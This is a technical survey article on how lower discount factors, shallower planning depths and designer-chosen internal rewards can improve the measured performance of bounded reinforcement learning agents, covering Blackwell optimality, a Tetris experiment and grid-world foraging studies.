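# Discount factor and planning horizon as performance levers for bounded reinforcement learners

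## Discount factors, planning depth and the designer's goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a game-playing program or a robot controller learns from rewards which actions to take. Nearly every method uses a discount factor, a number that sets how much future rewards count relative to present ones. Methods that plan by looking ahead also need a limit on how far they look. Even when a designer cares about results over a thousand steps, an agent often scores better on that long-run measure if it uses a lower discount factor, looks less far ahead, or pursues a reward other than the one used to score it. These changes help only some agents, and only under some conditions.

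### The decision problem

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability T(s′|s, a) that this action leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

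Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the return as the sum of the rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step it lies in the future:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Every term after the first contains a γ, so the return equals the immediate reward plus γ times the return from the next step onward. The value of a state under a policy is the return that the policy earns from that state on average. Putting the two facts together gives the Bellman equation:

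V_π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, π(s)) V_π(s′)

The value of a state is the reward for the policy's action there, plus γ times the average value of wherever that action leads. For the best possible policy the same equation holds with a choice in front:

V_opt(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) V_opt(s′) ]

If the model is known and small enough, a computer can solve this equation by starting from any guess at the values and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the guesses converge on a single answer. Cutting the error to a tenth takes at most 22 passes at γ = 0.9, but this bound grows with γ, to 230 passes at 0.99 and about 2,300 at 0.999. Saving computing time is thus one old and uncontroversial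 reason to use a smaller discount factor.

### What the discount stands for

In economics, γ expresses a preference about when rewards arrive. A reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now is worth γᵗ today, which amounts to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, or about 1% when γ is 0.99. Some tasks have such a rate built in, because money loses value or because the people concerned would rather have the benefit sooner.

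The discount factor γ can also represent the chance that the task continues after each step. Suppose someone switches the robot off with probability 1−γ after every step. The robot collects the reward t steps ahead only if it is still on after t steps, which happens with probability γᵗ. Its expected undiscounted total reward therefore equals the discounted return. Dewanto and Gallagher note that this equivalence requires the risk to be the same in every state and after every action. A robot that can fall down the stairs does not meet this condition, because its risk depends on where it is and how it moves.

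Many tasks have neither an interest rate nor a constant risk of ending, but their designers use a discount anyway. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a discount artificial and count it as part of the solution method. It keeps an endless sum of rewards finite, makes the repeated passes above converge, and reduces the random variation in estimates made from samples. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) instead calls the discount factor "part of the objective", which is also the classical view. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) grants that the discount should ideally come from the task, but observes that with deep neural networks a lower discount gives much more stable performance than γ = 1, even when the objective has no discounting.

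Practitioners often choose γ by rule of thumb. *XQCfD* (2026), a method for speeding up learning with prior data, sets γ to 1 − 5/T, where T is the episode length, and keeps it between 0.95 and 0.995. An episode of 500 steps gets γ = 0.99, which weights a reward at the end of the episode over a hundred times less than the same reward at the start. The designer is very unlikely to value rewards that way, so γ here is a setting that tends to make training work rather than a statement of the designer's goal.

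### Effective horizon and planning depth

A discount factor makes distant rewards negligible without ever cutting them off entirely. The usual measure of how far ahead rewards matter to an agent is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps. This is a fairly loose rule of thumb, because much of the discount's total weight lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that contains all but a chosen share ε of that weight. With ε set at 1%, this horizon is more than four times as long as the usual one.

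| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Share of weight beyond that horizon | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% | 4,603 |

The horizon is measured in decisions, not seconds. Murphy notes that if a controller acts every tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of two seconds. Making the controller act more often without changing γ therefore shortens its horizon in real time. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026) avoids this by fixing a horizon in physical time and deriving γ from it. For a horizon of 10 time units, acting once per unit gives γ = 0.9, and acting ten times per unit gives γ = 0.99.

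Planning depth is a harder limit. A planner with depth d works out the consequences of its actions for d steps and then stops. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, write the score of an action as

Q_d(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q_{d−1}(s′, a′) ], with Q₀ = 0

Here the reward may also depend on the next state. A planner of depth 0 scores every action at zero and chooses at random. At depth 1 it chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, and each further level lets it look one more step ahead. Setting Q₀ to zero ignores any rewards after the last step. Many planners instead set Q₀ to a leaf evaluation, which estimates the future value of the state where the search stopped.

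Designers often derive the planning depth from the discount factor γ. In UCT, a planning method that samples possible futures and grows a tree from them, they usually set the depth to 1/(1−γ). Dewanto and Gallagher show that ignoring everything after τ steps removes at most γ^τ R_max/(1−γ) from the return, where R_max is the largest reward possible in one step. With γ = 0.99 and a depth of 100, the worst-case loss is 37% of the largest possible return.

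*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives an example in which a discount and a planning cut-off favor different actions. One action leads after two steps to a reward of 2 per step, another after five steps to 10 per step, and a third after six steps to 11 per step. A planner that counts only five steps scores them 6, 0 and 0 and takes the first. With γ = 0.9 and no cut-off, the scores are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the planner takes the second. An agent that maximizes its average reward per step takes the third. A cut-off without a leaf evaluation ignores every reward beyond it, whereas a discount only shrinks distant rewards, so large ones can still affect the choice.

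### Two discounts and two rewards

Much of the confusion about discounting comes from using one symbol for two different quantities. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates them. The designer judges the agent by the evaluation discount, γ_eval, which is part of the problem and which the agent's builder cannot change. The agent learns or plans with the guidance discount, γ, which the builder may set to any value. The paper measures failure by the planning loss. The policy that is best for the agent's model under the guidance discount is run in the true task and scored under the evaluation discount. The planning loss is the difference between that score and the best achievable score, at the state where the difference is largest.

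Sorg and colleagues make the same separation for rewards. The objective reward expresses what the designer wants, and the internal reward is what the agent maximizes. Most research assumes without question that the two are identical, which Sorg and colleagues call a "confound". They let the designer tune the internal reward like any other setting, such as a learning rate, and keep whichever one yields the highest objective reward. An internal reward may look odd, such as one that rewards a foraging agent for trying actions it has not tried recently when the designer cares only about food.

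### Left or right

*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) uses a task small enough to solve by hand to show the effect a mismatch between the discounts can have. The agent makes one choice and then receives two rewards. Going left gives 0.5 and then 0.5 again, while going right gives 0 and then 2. The designer counts total reward, so γ_eval is 1 and going right is better, by 2 to 1.

An agent with guidance discount γ compares 0.5 + 0.5γ on the left with 2γ on the right. The two are equal when 0.5 = 1.5γ, that is, at γ = 1/3. Above that value the agent goes right and below it left. With γ = 0.2 the left is worth 0.6 and the right 0.4, so the agent goes left and collects 1 in total instead of 2. Its planning loss at the start is 1. Nothing has gone wrong with its model or its arithmetic, and it has found the exact optimum of the problem it was given. A planner of depth 1 makes the same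 mistake for another reason. It compares 0.5 with 0 and goes left whatever its discount. (Tessler and Mannor's own remedy was to keep the low discount and learn a different reward.)

Moving γ closer to γ_eval does not always improve an agent's performance, even with a perfect model. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, while the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. Without discounting, the right branch totals 0, so left is correct. An agent with discount factor γ values the right branch at 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 for any γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore makes the agent switch from the correct branch to the wrong one, because it now gives weight to the gain but still too little to the loss that follows. The agent chooses left again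 only once γ passes about 0.72.

### Why any gain must come from a limit

A short horizon does not beat a correct long one in any of these cases, and it cannot when the agent has the exact model and enough computation to find the policy with the highest value under γ_eval. Planning with another discount, depth or reward also produces a policy, which by definition cannot have a higher value than the best one. Changing the agent's goal can therefore at most produce a tie. Ties are common, since David Blackwell proved in 1962 that in a finite task all discounts close enough to 1 share an optimal policy, and switching to a goal that ties may save computing time. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, similarly, an agent free to use any mapping from past experience to actions has nothing to gain from an internal reward other than the designer's.

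Experiments regularly seem to contradict this. Tessler and Mannor trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with discount factors from 0.9 to 1 and scored them all on undiscounted reward over episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Performance peaked at about 0.99 and fell beyond that. Samiei and colleagues found something similar without a neural network. Their agents had 5,000 steps to collect 40 rewards scattered over a 25-by-25 grid, and those with effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps outperformed the rest, including an agent with no discounting. In a second task, with a single distant goal, horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well. Each average comes from only five runs, but the difference between the tasks is large.

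The argument and the experiments are compatible because the experimental agents are bounded. They lack data, computation, memory or the means to represent the right values. The grid agents, for instance, stored values only by position and orientation, with no record of which rewards they had already collected. A long-range estimate may well be worse than none for such an agent.

Limits of this kind act through the horizon in different ways. One such limit is that the agent must usually estimate its model from data. In the left-or-right task, suppose that going right truly gives rewards of 0 and then 0.8, but a few lucky observations have led the agent to estimate the second reward at 2. An agent with γ = 1 goes right and collects 0.8. An agent with γ = 0.2 values left at 0.6 and right at 0.4, so it goes left and collects 1. The low discount factor does better here because it gives little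 weight to the overestimated reward. Had the estimate of 2 been right, the agent would have collected 1 less by going left than by going right. Planning as if the estimated model were exact, which engineers call certainty-equivalence planning, exposes the agent to such errors at every step of its horizon.

Approximation error is another limit. If each pass of the Bellman equation adds an error of up to ε, the next pass carries γ times that error forward and adds its own, so the total can reach ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1−γ). The worst case is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 1,000ε at γ = 0.999. Shallow search causes a different problem. When no reward lies within reach of the search, every action scores the same and the planner picks one at random. Lowering the discount factor doesn't help in this case, but an internal reward for something nearby can give the search a direction.

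These mechanisms explain how a shorter horizon or a different reward can help, but they do not guarantee that it will. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) accepts that lower discounts simplify the policies an agent can learn and guard against overfitting, but rules them out for long tasks whose only reward comes at the end. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 200 steps away is discounted to less than a billionth, so almost any error in the agent's estimates will outweigh it.

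## Lower discounts in approximate planning, 1962 to 2008

Ronald Howard had already solved finite tasks with a discount below 1. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) studied the harder case in which a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, treating it as the limit of discounted tasks as γ approaches 1. This led to the theorem, mentioned in the previous section, that in a task with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every discount close enough to 1.

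Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give a short proof that the set of optimal policies stops changing once the discount γ is close enough to 1. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations, one per state, and solving them gives each state's value as a ratio of polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio. Unless it is zero for every γ, it is zero at only finitely many, because a polynomial has finitely many roots. A finite task has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so any two of them can change order at only finitely many discounts. The largest of these discounts is below 1. Between it and 1 the ranking of the policies never changes, so a policy that is optimal at one discount in that range is optimal at all of them.

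Grand-Clément and Petrik call the threshold the Blackwell discount factor. It is the smallest value above which the set of optimal policies stays the same up to 1. Its value is 1/3 in the left-or-right task of the previous section and about 0.72 in the fork that Samiei and colleagues describe. The theorem assumes a finite task, because with infinitely many states or actions there may be no policy that stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

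### Why the threshold is hard to know

In *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*, Sladký remarked that Blackwell had established existence "nonconstructively". The proof shows that a largest crossing point exists but gives no practical way to find it. Comparing every pair of policies would work in principle, but a task with 20 states and two actions has about a million policies and half a trillion pairs.

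The number of states and actions does not determine how high γ must be either, as Grand-Clément and Petrik show with a two-state task. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or move to the second state for a reward of −1. The second state then gives a small reward ε at every step forever. Moving is worth −1 + γε/(1−γ), which is positive once γ exceeds 1/(1+ε). The threshold is 0.990 for ε = 0.01 and 0.9999 for ε = 0.0001. Moving is like paying 1 for a perpetual income of ε, which is worthwhile only if the interest rate is below ε. A designer who knows ε only roughly cannot say how high γ must be.

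A policy that stops changing as γ rises may still change at a higher γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions. The first yields a reward of 1 immediately, the second yields 0, then 6, then −8, and the third yields 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. The first action is optimal for γ below 1/4, the second is optimal between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first is optimal again from 1/2 up. At exactly γ = 3/4 the third action ties with the first, so a solver run at that discount may return an action whose undiscounted total is 8/9 instead of 1. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, although the best action is already optimal from 1/2. Earlier work, including that of Dewanto and Gallagher, had used the lower of these two numbers. Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that two policies can alternate as the optimal one over any number of intervals, with the switches at any chosen discounts,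 so a policy that is optimal at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 may not be optimal at 0.995.

What one can compute is an upper bound, provided that all rewards and probabilities are fractions. The threshold is then a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and 1 is a root of the same polynomial. A result from number theory limits how close together two distinct roots can lie. For a task with n states, Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain a threshold below 1 − η, where

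η = 1 / [2 N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N], with N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n · r · m^(2n) · 4ⁿ

Here m is a common denominator of all the rewards and probabilities, and r is the largest numerator among the rewards. This was the first such bound to hold without assumptions about the task's structure, but it is extremely conservative. For the two-state task with ε = 0.01, the true threshold is 0.990, while η is about 4 × 10⁻³⁸, so small that ordinary computer arithmetic cannot distinguish the resulting discount from 1.

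Later work has narrowed the gap. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, improved the bounds but judged them "still very close to 1", too close to yield fast algorithms. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, do much better by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. Their bound puts the interest rate at the threshold, (1−γ)/γ, at no less than

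1 / [4 W M^(n−1) C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)]

where W is the largest reward after scaling all rewards to whole numbers, M is a common denominator of the transition probabilities, and C is the binomial coefficient. For the same two-state task this gives 1/1,200, against a true value of 1/100. A discount of 0.9992 is therefore certain to be high enough.

Better mathematics cannot remove the problem altogether, because some tasks have thresholds that close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one that amounts to a coin-flipping game. The agent can wait and receive no reward, or accept a reward of −1 to start a run of coin flips. Any tail sends it back to the start, and 20 heads in a row take it to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The task has only 21 states, but playing is worthwhile only if the interest rate is below about one in a million, which means an effective horizon of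 over a million steps.

### Speed against quality

Blackwell's theorem fits the simple view that lowering the discount factor trades quality for speed. Raising γ above the threshold adds work without changing the optimal policies, while lowering it below the threshold saves work but may make the resulting policy worse. The savings can be even larger for an agent without a model than for the repeated Bellman passes of the previous section. Gaubert and colleagues note that some methods that learn from samples need work that grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ), so going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by 1,000. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, describe this trade of quality for speed as the general assumption of their field.

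The same reasoning guided work on tasks whose goal is the highest average reward per step. As γ nears 1, the discounted value of a policy approaches g/(1−γ) + h, where g is its average reward and h corrects for rewards before the agent settles into its long-run behavior. The first term grows without limit, so the policy with the best average has the highest value when γ is high enough. In the two-state task, moving brings an average reward of ε but a one-time loss of about 1, so it is worthwhile only when the horizon is long.

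The required horizon depends on the mixing time, the number of steps after which the agent's state barely depends on where it started. Kakade (2001), in *Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards*, proved a bound on the average reward of a policy found using a discount factor, and the bound depends on how that factor compares with the mixing time. When the mixing time is short, a short horizon can be enough because even a short stretch of the agent's future resembles the long run. A designer who will accept an average reward slightly below the best can often use a discount factor far below the Blackwell threshold.

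Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, analyzed the trade-off in detail for an agent that adjusts its policy directly. The agent estimates from simulation which small change in the policy's numerical parameters would raise its average reward fastest. To do so, it must decide which earlier actions deserve credit for each reward. Their algorithm keeps a running record of how the parameters influenced past steps. At every step it multiplies the record by γ and adds the newest influence, so an action taken t steps before a reward gets credit weighted by γᵗ. This record takes no more memory at γ = 0.999 than at 0.9. Cutting the record off after a fixed number of steps would serve a similar purpose, but the agent would have to store every step inside that window.

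A low γ biases the estimate, since it gives actions with slow effects too little credit. A high γ makes it noisy, since each reward then gets attributed to a great many actions, most of which had little to do with it. Baxter and Bartlett prove that the bias vanishes as γ approaches 1, and they bound the error in the direction of the estimate by a constant that depends on the task times

(1−γ) / (1−γ|λ₂|)

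λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition probability matrix. The influence of the agent's starting point shrinks by a factor of roughly |λ₂| per step. With |λ₂| = 0.9, the expression is 0.53 at γ = 0.9, 0.09 at 0.99 and 0.01 at 0.999. With |λ₂| = 0.99, mixing takes about ten times as long, and the expression doesn't fall to 0.09 until γ = 0.999. The variance grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ). Kakade later showed that the biased gradient is the exact gradient of a related discounted problem, and used this to bound how good a policy an agent can reach by following it.

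Here a lower discount can already improve the result, at least for an agent with limited simulation. But more simulation averages out the noise, and the higher discount then gives the better result, so the trade is still between time and quality. Baxter and Bartlett turned to this method because of another problem, which extra time does not solve. If an agent can represent values only approximately, choosing the actions that look best under those values can make its policy worse, even when some function it can represent would have led to the optimal policy.

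### The Tetris experiment

Petrik and Scherrer found a case of this kind in the video game Tetris. The player stacks falling pieces on a board 10 squares wide, and each completed line disappears and scores a point. A line is worth the same early or late, so the natural discount is 1. The game has far too many boards for a table of values, so approximate value iteration estimates a board's value from a set of features that describe it. Each pass computes improved values with the Bellman equation and then fits the estimate to them as closely as the features allow.

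They tried discounts of 0.8, 0.84, 0.88, 0.92, 0.96 and 1. For each, they ran the learner 10 times, tracked its policy over 100 passes, and scored the policy by the average number of lines it removed in 100 games, without discounting. The learner removed about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1 and a little over 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88. The best earlier results from approximate dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration with fitted values, were about 6,000.

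The best-performing discounts have effective horizons of only six to eight pieces. A game of 20,000 lines lasts about 50,000 pieces, since a line takes 10 squares and a piece fills 4. The learner that gave almost no weight to anything beyond the next few dozen pieces survived five times as long as the one that gave the whole game equal weight. The study covers one game and one set of features, but it used ten separate learning runs per discount, so a fivefold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

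### Discount error and approximation error

To explain the result, Petrik and Scherrer split the planning loss in two. Blackwell's theorem helps at the outset, because it lets them replace the undiscounted game with one whose evaluation discount γ_eval is slightly below 1. Write V*_γ for the best possible values under a discount γ, and V^π_γ for the values of the policy π that the learner actually finds with guidance discount γ. The planning loss is the largest difference between V*_γ_eval and V^π_γ_eval in any state. If no reward is negative, a policy's value can only fall when the discount falls, so V^π_γ_eval is at least V^π_γ. Putting the smaller quantity in its place can only increase the difference, and therefore

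planning loss ≤ max (V*_γ_eval − V*_γ) + max (V*_γ − V^π_γ)

The first term is the discount error, the loss from solving a problem with the wrong discount factor. The second is the approximation error, the loss from solving that problem imperfectly.

The discount error is the easier one to bound. Take the policy that is best under γ_eval and value it under both discounts. A reward t steps away loses γ_eval^t − γ^t of its weight. If every reward is as large as possible, R_max, these losses add up to R_max/(1−γ_eval) − R_max/(1−γ), or

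discount error ≤ R_max (γ_eval − γ) / [(1−γ)(1−γ_eval)]

For the approximation error they start from a standard textbook bound, 2γ/(1−γ)² times the largest error made in a single pass. One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects the build-up of errors from pass to pass. The other is there because an agent that acts on wrong values may repeat its mistake at every step. The error in a single pass is likely to grow with the horizon too, since the values themselves do. Suppose one state pays 0 forever and another pays 1 forever, and the learner can only give both the same value. The best it can do is to guess the middle, which is wrong by 1/[2(1−γ)] in each state. Petrik and Scherrer therefore assume an error of at most εR_max/(1−γ) per pass, with ε no larger than 1/2, and get

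approximation error ≤ 2γεR_max / (1−γ)³

As γ increases to γ_eval, the first bound falls to zero and the second rises steeply. Their example uses γ_eval = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 10.

| Guidance discount γ | Bound on discount error | Bound on approximation error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| 0.5 | 80.0 | 0.8 | 80.8 |
| 0.7 | 66.7 | 5.2 | 71.9 |
| 0.774 | 55.8 | 13.4 | 69.2 |
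| 0.8 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 70.0 |
| 0.85 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 83.7 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 180.0 | 180.0 |

The sum is lowest at a discount just under 0.8. Setting its derivative to zero gives the exact position of the minimum:

γ = (2ε+1) − √[(2ε+1)² + (2ε−1)]

In this formula, the best guidance discount depends only on the approximation error ε, not on γ_eval. It drops to 0 when ε reaches 1/2, the error of a learner that guesses the same middle value everywhere. γ_eval matters only for whether the minimum lies below it, which happens when ε exceeds (1−γ_eval)²/[2(1+2γ_eval)]. This threshold is about 0.002 for γ_eval = 0.9 and about 0.00002 for 0.99. If these bounds described real losses, almost any approximation error would justify a lower discount in a task with a long horizon.

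### Why the bounds were not enough

The possible loss of 180 in the last row of the table is meaningless, because with rewards between 0 and 10 and γ_eval = 0.9, every policy is worth between 0 and 100. Petrik and Scherrer show that such overestimates are typical. In any given task, the true approximation error grows at most in proportion to 1/(1−γ), because the values themselves grow at that rate. The bound grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ), or with its square if the error per pass stays constant. In a version of blackjack with γ = 0.999, even the squared form could overstate the error by a factor of up to 1,000.

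One of their examples shows why. In a task with two states, the agent can stay in the first for a reward of 1 per step, or collect 2 and move to the second, which pays 2 per step from then on. An agent that wrongly stays put loses 1 per step, or 1/(1−γ) in all. A common bound on this loss, based on how badly the agent's values violate the Bellman equation, is 1/(1−γ)². The bound multiplies the violation in the first state by the whole horizon, as if the agent met it at every step, but under the better policy the agent leaves that state immediately and never returns.

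The proof that the textbook bound is tight uses a different task for each discount, with rewards that depend on γ. No single task makes the bound tight at every discount. In Tetris the task stays fixed while the discount changes, so the bound's tightness does not contradict these results.

The realistic growth rate takes away most of the explanation. Suppose the approximation error is c/(1−γ) for some constant c. With no negative rewards it cannot exceed the value of the best policy, so c is at most R_max. Adding the bound on the discount error gives

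R_max/(1−γ_eval) − (R_max − c)/(1−γ)

This sum never rises as γ increases, so the best choice is γ = γ_eval. Lowering γ reduces the approximation error but increases the discount error by at least as much.

### Sparse rewards

Petrik and Scherrer's second explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. The bound on the discount error allows for a maximal reward at every step, but a player completes a line only about once every 2.5 pieces, so discounting causes less error than the bound permits. Errors in the estimated values, however, arise with every piece. A lower discount should therefore reduce the approximation error by more than it increases the discount error.

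To make this precise, they assume that each reward is 0 or 1 and that the number of rewards up to any point is at most one for every q steps. If the rewards came exactly q steps apart, the discount error would be

1/(1−γ_eval^q) − 1/(1−γ^q)

Real rewards come irregularly, and the proof compares them with this schedule by shifting each one to an earlier slot. Shifting a late reward is harmless because it only increases the weight the reward loses under the lower discount. But it can reduce the loss for an early reward, since a reward in the first step loses no weight. The theorem therefore sets aside the rewards of the first few dozen steps and adds them back as a separate constant.

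Petrik and Scherrer then consider when lowering the discount factor from γ_eval = 0.99 to 0.89 helps. If rewards came at every step, the discount error could reach 91. With one reward per 2.5 pieces, it is at most about 36, ignoring the correction for early rewards. If the approximation error is ε/(1−γ), lowering the discount factor cuts it from 100ε to about 9ε. This reduction exceeds the discount error once ε is above roughly 0.4, which agrees with the figure they report.

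This condition is demanding, because at one reward per 2.5 pieces the best possible value under a discount of 0.99 is about 40, and a learner with an ε of 0.4 may lose nearly all of it. A discount of 0.99 also fits the experiment poorly. A game of 4,000 lines lasts about 10,000 pieces, but this discount puts 99% of its weight on the first 459, so that game and one five times as long would have almost the same value. Petrik and Scherrer say that they do not know the right value for Tetris and offer 0.99 only as an illustration. Their argument makes it plausible that sparse rewards favor a lower discount, but it does not predict the range from 0.84 to 0.88, let alone a fivefold gain.

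They also compared two versions of a seven-state chain, one with a single reward of 1 and the other with random rewards throughout. Lowering the discount looked more attractive in the single-reward version. However, "sparse" means different things for Tetris and for the long tasks in the previous section. Tetris rewards come regularly and soon, so even a horizon of eight pieces includes about three of them, while the long tasks give their only reward at the end.

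Petrik and Scherrer concede that their analysis relies on loose bounds, and that it may be hard to predict from these bounds how the discount will affect a real learner. They recommend using the theory to pick a promising discount and then testing nearby values, which is practical because the discount is a single number with a limited range.

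## Designed rewards for agents that plan too shallowly, 2009 to 2016

Discounts are easy to test, but no discount helps a planner whose search stops before it reaches any reward. Changing the reward can help, but there are far more possible rewards than discounts, and a bad choice can make the agent behave worse. Between 2009 and 2016, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and their students at the University of Michigan treated choosing a reward as an optimization problem and developed ways for an agent to solve it while running.

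### The optimal reward problem

The idea came from research on animals. Monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles without getting food, and hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trace this behavior to evolution. Evolution favors reproductive success, but an animal learns from reward signals in its own brain, and the two need not match. An animal that finds exploring rewarding may leave more offspring than one that finds only food rewarding.

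The designer of an artificial agent can likewise choose an internal reward that differs from the objective reward. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis, states the choice as

R* = arg max_{R∈C} E[U(h)]

Here C is the set of candidate rewards, and h is the history of observations and actions that results when the agent acts with internal reward R. U(h) is the total or average objective reward over that history. The simplest way to solve the problem is to run the agent with every candidate by brute force. If C includes the objective reward, the exact solution cannot do worse than the usual practice of giving the agent that reward.

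The best internal reward depends on the agent as well as the task, and it can contradict the designer's preferences. Sorg shows this in a grid world where an agent can eat worms worth 0.04 each, or carry a worm to a pond and eat a fish worth 1. The agent learns by trial and error and needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. With a lifetime of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. For these lifetimes, the best reward the search found strongly rewards eating worms and heavily penalizes eating fish, which reverses the designer's ranking. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward found rewards fish and penalizes worms. Agents given the designer's reward, shifted by the constant that worked best, switched to fishing only when they had about 40,000 steps.

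### Six kinds of agent

In their 2010 paper, Sorg and colleagues compare six agents to separate the effect of the reward from that of the agent's other settings, such as planning depth and learning rate.

| | Settings the designer happens to use | Best settings within the available resources | Best settings without any limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | A | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

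Moving right or down in this table can never lower performance, because each move only adds to the designer's options. The difference between B and C is the performance lost to limited resources when the designer keeps the objective reward. The paper's main claim is that E does better than B in many tasks, so a different reward recovers part of that loss.

Their conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a different reward means, in the table, that C does as well as F. (The paper names E and F here, but its reasoning concerns C and F, and Sorg's thesis corrects the pair.) The thesis no longer treats this as a conjecture, since the unlimited settings already include the best possible behavior. The possible gain from a new reward therefore shrinks to nothing as the limits loosen.

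Finding the best settings is usually intractable, so the experiments compare ordinary agents with the same agents under a new reward. Better settings might therefore have closed the performance gap without any change of reward. Varying the planning depth partly addresses this possibility, because depth is the setting that matters most for a shallow planner.

### The foraging experiment

The test world is a three-by-three grid. Walls between the rows turn them into corridors that connect only at the left edge. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. The agent can move in four directions or eat, and when it eats the worm, a new one appears at random at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms per step as possible. The agent sees everything, including the worm. An agent that always takes the shortest route needs six or seven steps per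 worm, and so eats about 0.158 worms per step.

The agent estimates the transition probabilities from its own experience and plans to a fixed depth d, with no leaf evaluation. The reward of 1 arrives one step after the agent eats. In the worst case, the agent must look eight steps ahead, because it needs six moves to get from the end of one outer corridor to the end of the other, one step to eat, and one more to receive the reward. When the reward is beyond the search depth, the agent moves at random and may wander in and out of a dead end for a long time, even though it can see the worm.

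Sorg and colleagues gave the agent a second source of reward for actions it had not taken recently:

R(s, a) = β₁ · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. The bonus term is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred. With a positive β₂, an agent that sees no worm within reach heads for places it has not visited lately, so it searches the corridors more systematically than a random walk would. Unlike bonuses that fade with experience, this one persists, which suits a world where the food keeps moving.

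They searched for the best pair of weights at each depth from 0 to 9. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change the agent's choices, so they only needed to search pairs on a circle of radius 1. They scored each candidate by its objective reward over 10,000 steps. Then they ran the best pair and the plain objective reward for 200,000 steps each and averaged the results over 200 trials.

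At depth 0 the agent does not plan, so the reward makes no difference. From depth 8 on, the objective reward leads to optimal behavior and the bonus adds nothing. Between these depths, the new reward brought large gains. At some depths the agent did as well as or better than one that planned two steps deeper with the objective reward. This saves considerable computation, since the work of an exhaustive search multiplies with every added step. But the designers picked a bonus that suited this world, and the comparison leaves out the computation used to search for the weights.

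Even the agent with the objective reward did not pursue exactly what the designer wanted, because the designer counted all worms equally, regardless of when they were eaten, while the agent planned with a discount factor of 0.99. Sorg explains that without discounting, a planner of limited depth has no reason to eat a worm now if it can still eat it at the last step it sees. A discount factor slightly below 1 gives it a reason to eat the worm sooner. The experiment therefore used both the reward and the discount factor as levers, but varied only the reward.

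The same recency bonus also helped an agent limited by memory instead of planning depth. In a second version of the world, the agent could plan to any depth but could see the worm only when standing on it, and it did not remember which corridors it had checked. With the objective reward, it kept returning to the same place and ate 0.0000086 worms per step, compared with 0.006 for an agent that moved at random. With the bonus, it ate 0.0745 per step. An agent that kept track of where the worm could still be ate 0.115.

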